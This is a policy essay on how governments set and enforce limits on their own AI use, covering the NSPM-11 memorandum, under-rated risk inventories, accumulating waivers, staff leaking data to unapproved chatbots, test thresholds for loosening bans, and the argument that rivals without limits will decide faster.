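Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gives the government, rather than AI companies, control over the systems it uses. Agencies must write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system in use without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They must bring in models from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

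The control over changes would help any threshold that relies on testing, because an agency needs to know that it is still using the version it tested. But it could also delay an urgent repair, such as a fix for a model that leaks secrets, so the contract should require the government to reply within a set number of hours.

The penalty for repeat offenders is riskier because it may discourage suppliers from reporting problems. If a supplier warns three times that its model gives unstable advice about missile tests and asks the agency to stop using it for that purpose, an official could treat the warnings as a pattern of obstruction. Contracts could protect suppliers that give warnings and require agencies to record and answer them, while denying suppliers any power to interrupt an operation.

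Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum does not settle who decides what AI may lawfully do. He would give that authority to Congress. Congress is the best place to set the few outright bans, because those should survive a change of president. The executive is better placed to run the tiers below the bans, because it can see the work and change a safeguard within days. Companies should have to disclose what their tests show, and courts can hold Congress, the executive and companies to the law.

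### How a rule fails in practice

A threshold can fail without being repealed, most simply when an office rates its own use of AI just below it. The January 2025 version of the US government's combined AI inventory for 2024 listed more than 2,000 uses, and agencies had placed about 350 of them in the high-stakes categories of the time. It's impossible to tell from the inventory whether the other uses are harmless or whether offices rated their stakes too low.

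Such lists may be unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. The lists have since become harder to check because agencies are using more AI. In July 2025 the GAO reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in one year. To test its ratings, an agency could have an outsider rate a random sample of 50 uses that it placed below the threshold. If five belonged above it, about a tenth of all the low ratings would probably be wrong, and the agency should re-examine the rest.

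Waivers can build up in a similar way. Suppose an agency grants ten one-year waivers every year and renews nine out of ten when they expire. It will have about 41 in force after five years and eventually about 100, without anyone having decided to exempt that many systems. A cap on the total would force officials, once they reached it, to end an old waiver before granting a new one.

Senior people also get exceptions most easily. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. He had special permission to use the chatbot while his department blocked it for most staff. The agency described his use as short-term and limited.

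Other people use AI tools without asking for permission. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, which runs a housing programme for Australian flood victims, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved. The authority said the file contained personal details of up to 3,000 people, and it did not tell the public until October. An approved chatbot would have removed one reason for the upload, but the authority also needed software to block it. Policy work done with an unapproved chatbot is harder to detect than a leaked spreadsheet, because an official can describe a problem to the chatbot at home and later type the answer into a memo.

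Secrecy hides all these failures from outsiders. The public inventories leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where some of the most dangerous uses would be. Publishing every use would help foreign governments, but an inspector general with a security clearance can examine the systems and report missing safeguards publicly. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of the chatbots its clinicians used. An inspector could check whether such a process exists for AI advice on sanctions without revealing the advice.

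### Changing the threshold as models improve

Better models don't always justify looser limits. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, so good enough test results could in principle resolve it. Its objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can infer more from the same data. Whoever writes a limit should record the reason for it. Otherwise a later official may relax the limit because test scores have risen, even if it wasn't based on accuracy.

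NSPM-11 requires annual reviews of key guidance. A yearly review is reasonable for the rule, but a year is too long for permission to use a particular model, which the supplier may replace within months. That permission should end when the version changes and resume once the new version passes the agency's tests.

Suppose a trade ministry forbids AI to recommend tariff rates and an office asks to lift the ban. The ministry could require:

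- no serious errors in 300 test cases with known answers, enough to suggest an error rate below about 1%
- the same recommendation in at least 19 of 20 reworded runs
- reviewers who catch at least three-quarters of planted errors
- a report from an evaluator who works for neither the office nor the supplier

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but the ministry should fix them before it sees any results. People would still need to review the choice of rate, because the test cases cover only the parts of the work that have right answers. The ban on letting AI choose the response to a missile test should stay until somebody finds a way to measure the quality of that advice, however well newer models do at other things.

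Tightening limits should be faster than loosening them. One named official should be able to suspend a use on the day a serious error reaches a minister, a supplier reports a dangerous flaw, or reviewers start to miss too many planted errors. A mistaken permission can do far more harm than a mistaken suspension, which usually slows work for some days. Frequent suspensions could still make a useful tool unusable, so each should expire after, say, 60 days unless investigators show why it should continue. In a tier where an error could start a war, the suspension should instead last until the official who wants to resume use makes the case for it.

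### Rivals without limits

The most common argument against such limits is that a rival without them will decide faster. The White House wants AI to give the United States "technological overmatch against every adversary". The argument is right for missile defence and some cyber operations, where the side that reacts a few seconds later may lose. Requiring a committee to approve each response in those cases would be reckless.

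It is weaker for policy advice, because drafting seldom delays a decision. In the gallium case the ministry has two weeks, and all five forms of human review take less than six hours of staff time. The ministry spends the rest of the two weeks finding out what manufacturers need, settling the dispute between the finance and foreign ministries, and waiting for the minister. A rival that skips the review saves an afternoon, but it may also act sooner on a wrong figure, or on advice that would have changed if someone had reworded the question.

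Speed can also make both sides less safe. If one government shortens its response to a missile test from six hours to ten minutes, the other has a reason to do the same, and neither then has time to check whether the first report was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists warns against adopting AI "faster than we can test and govern" and notes that Pentagon strategy documents call for a "wartime" attitude to removing obstacles in testing.

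A stronger objection is that, even if all this is true, nobody can check whether a rival keeps its own limits. Governments could respond by adopting the limits that are worth having even if the rival has none. Human control over nuclear launch is one, since a launch on a false alarm could bring destruction on the country that ordered it, whatever rules its enemy follows. Checking the ownership figure in a sanctions paper is another. A six-month assessment of every new translation tool is not worth having on those terms, and a government worried about falling behind should cut that first.
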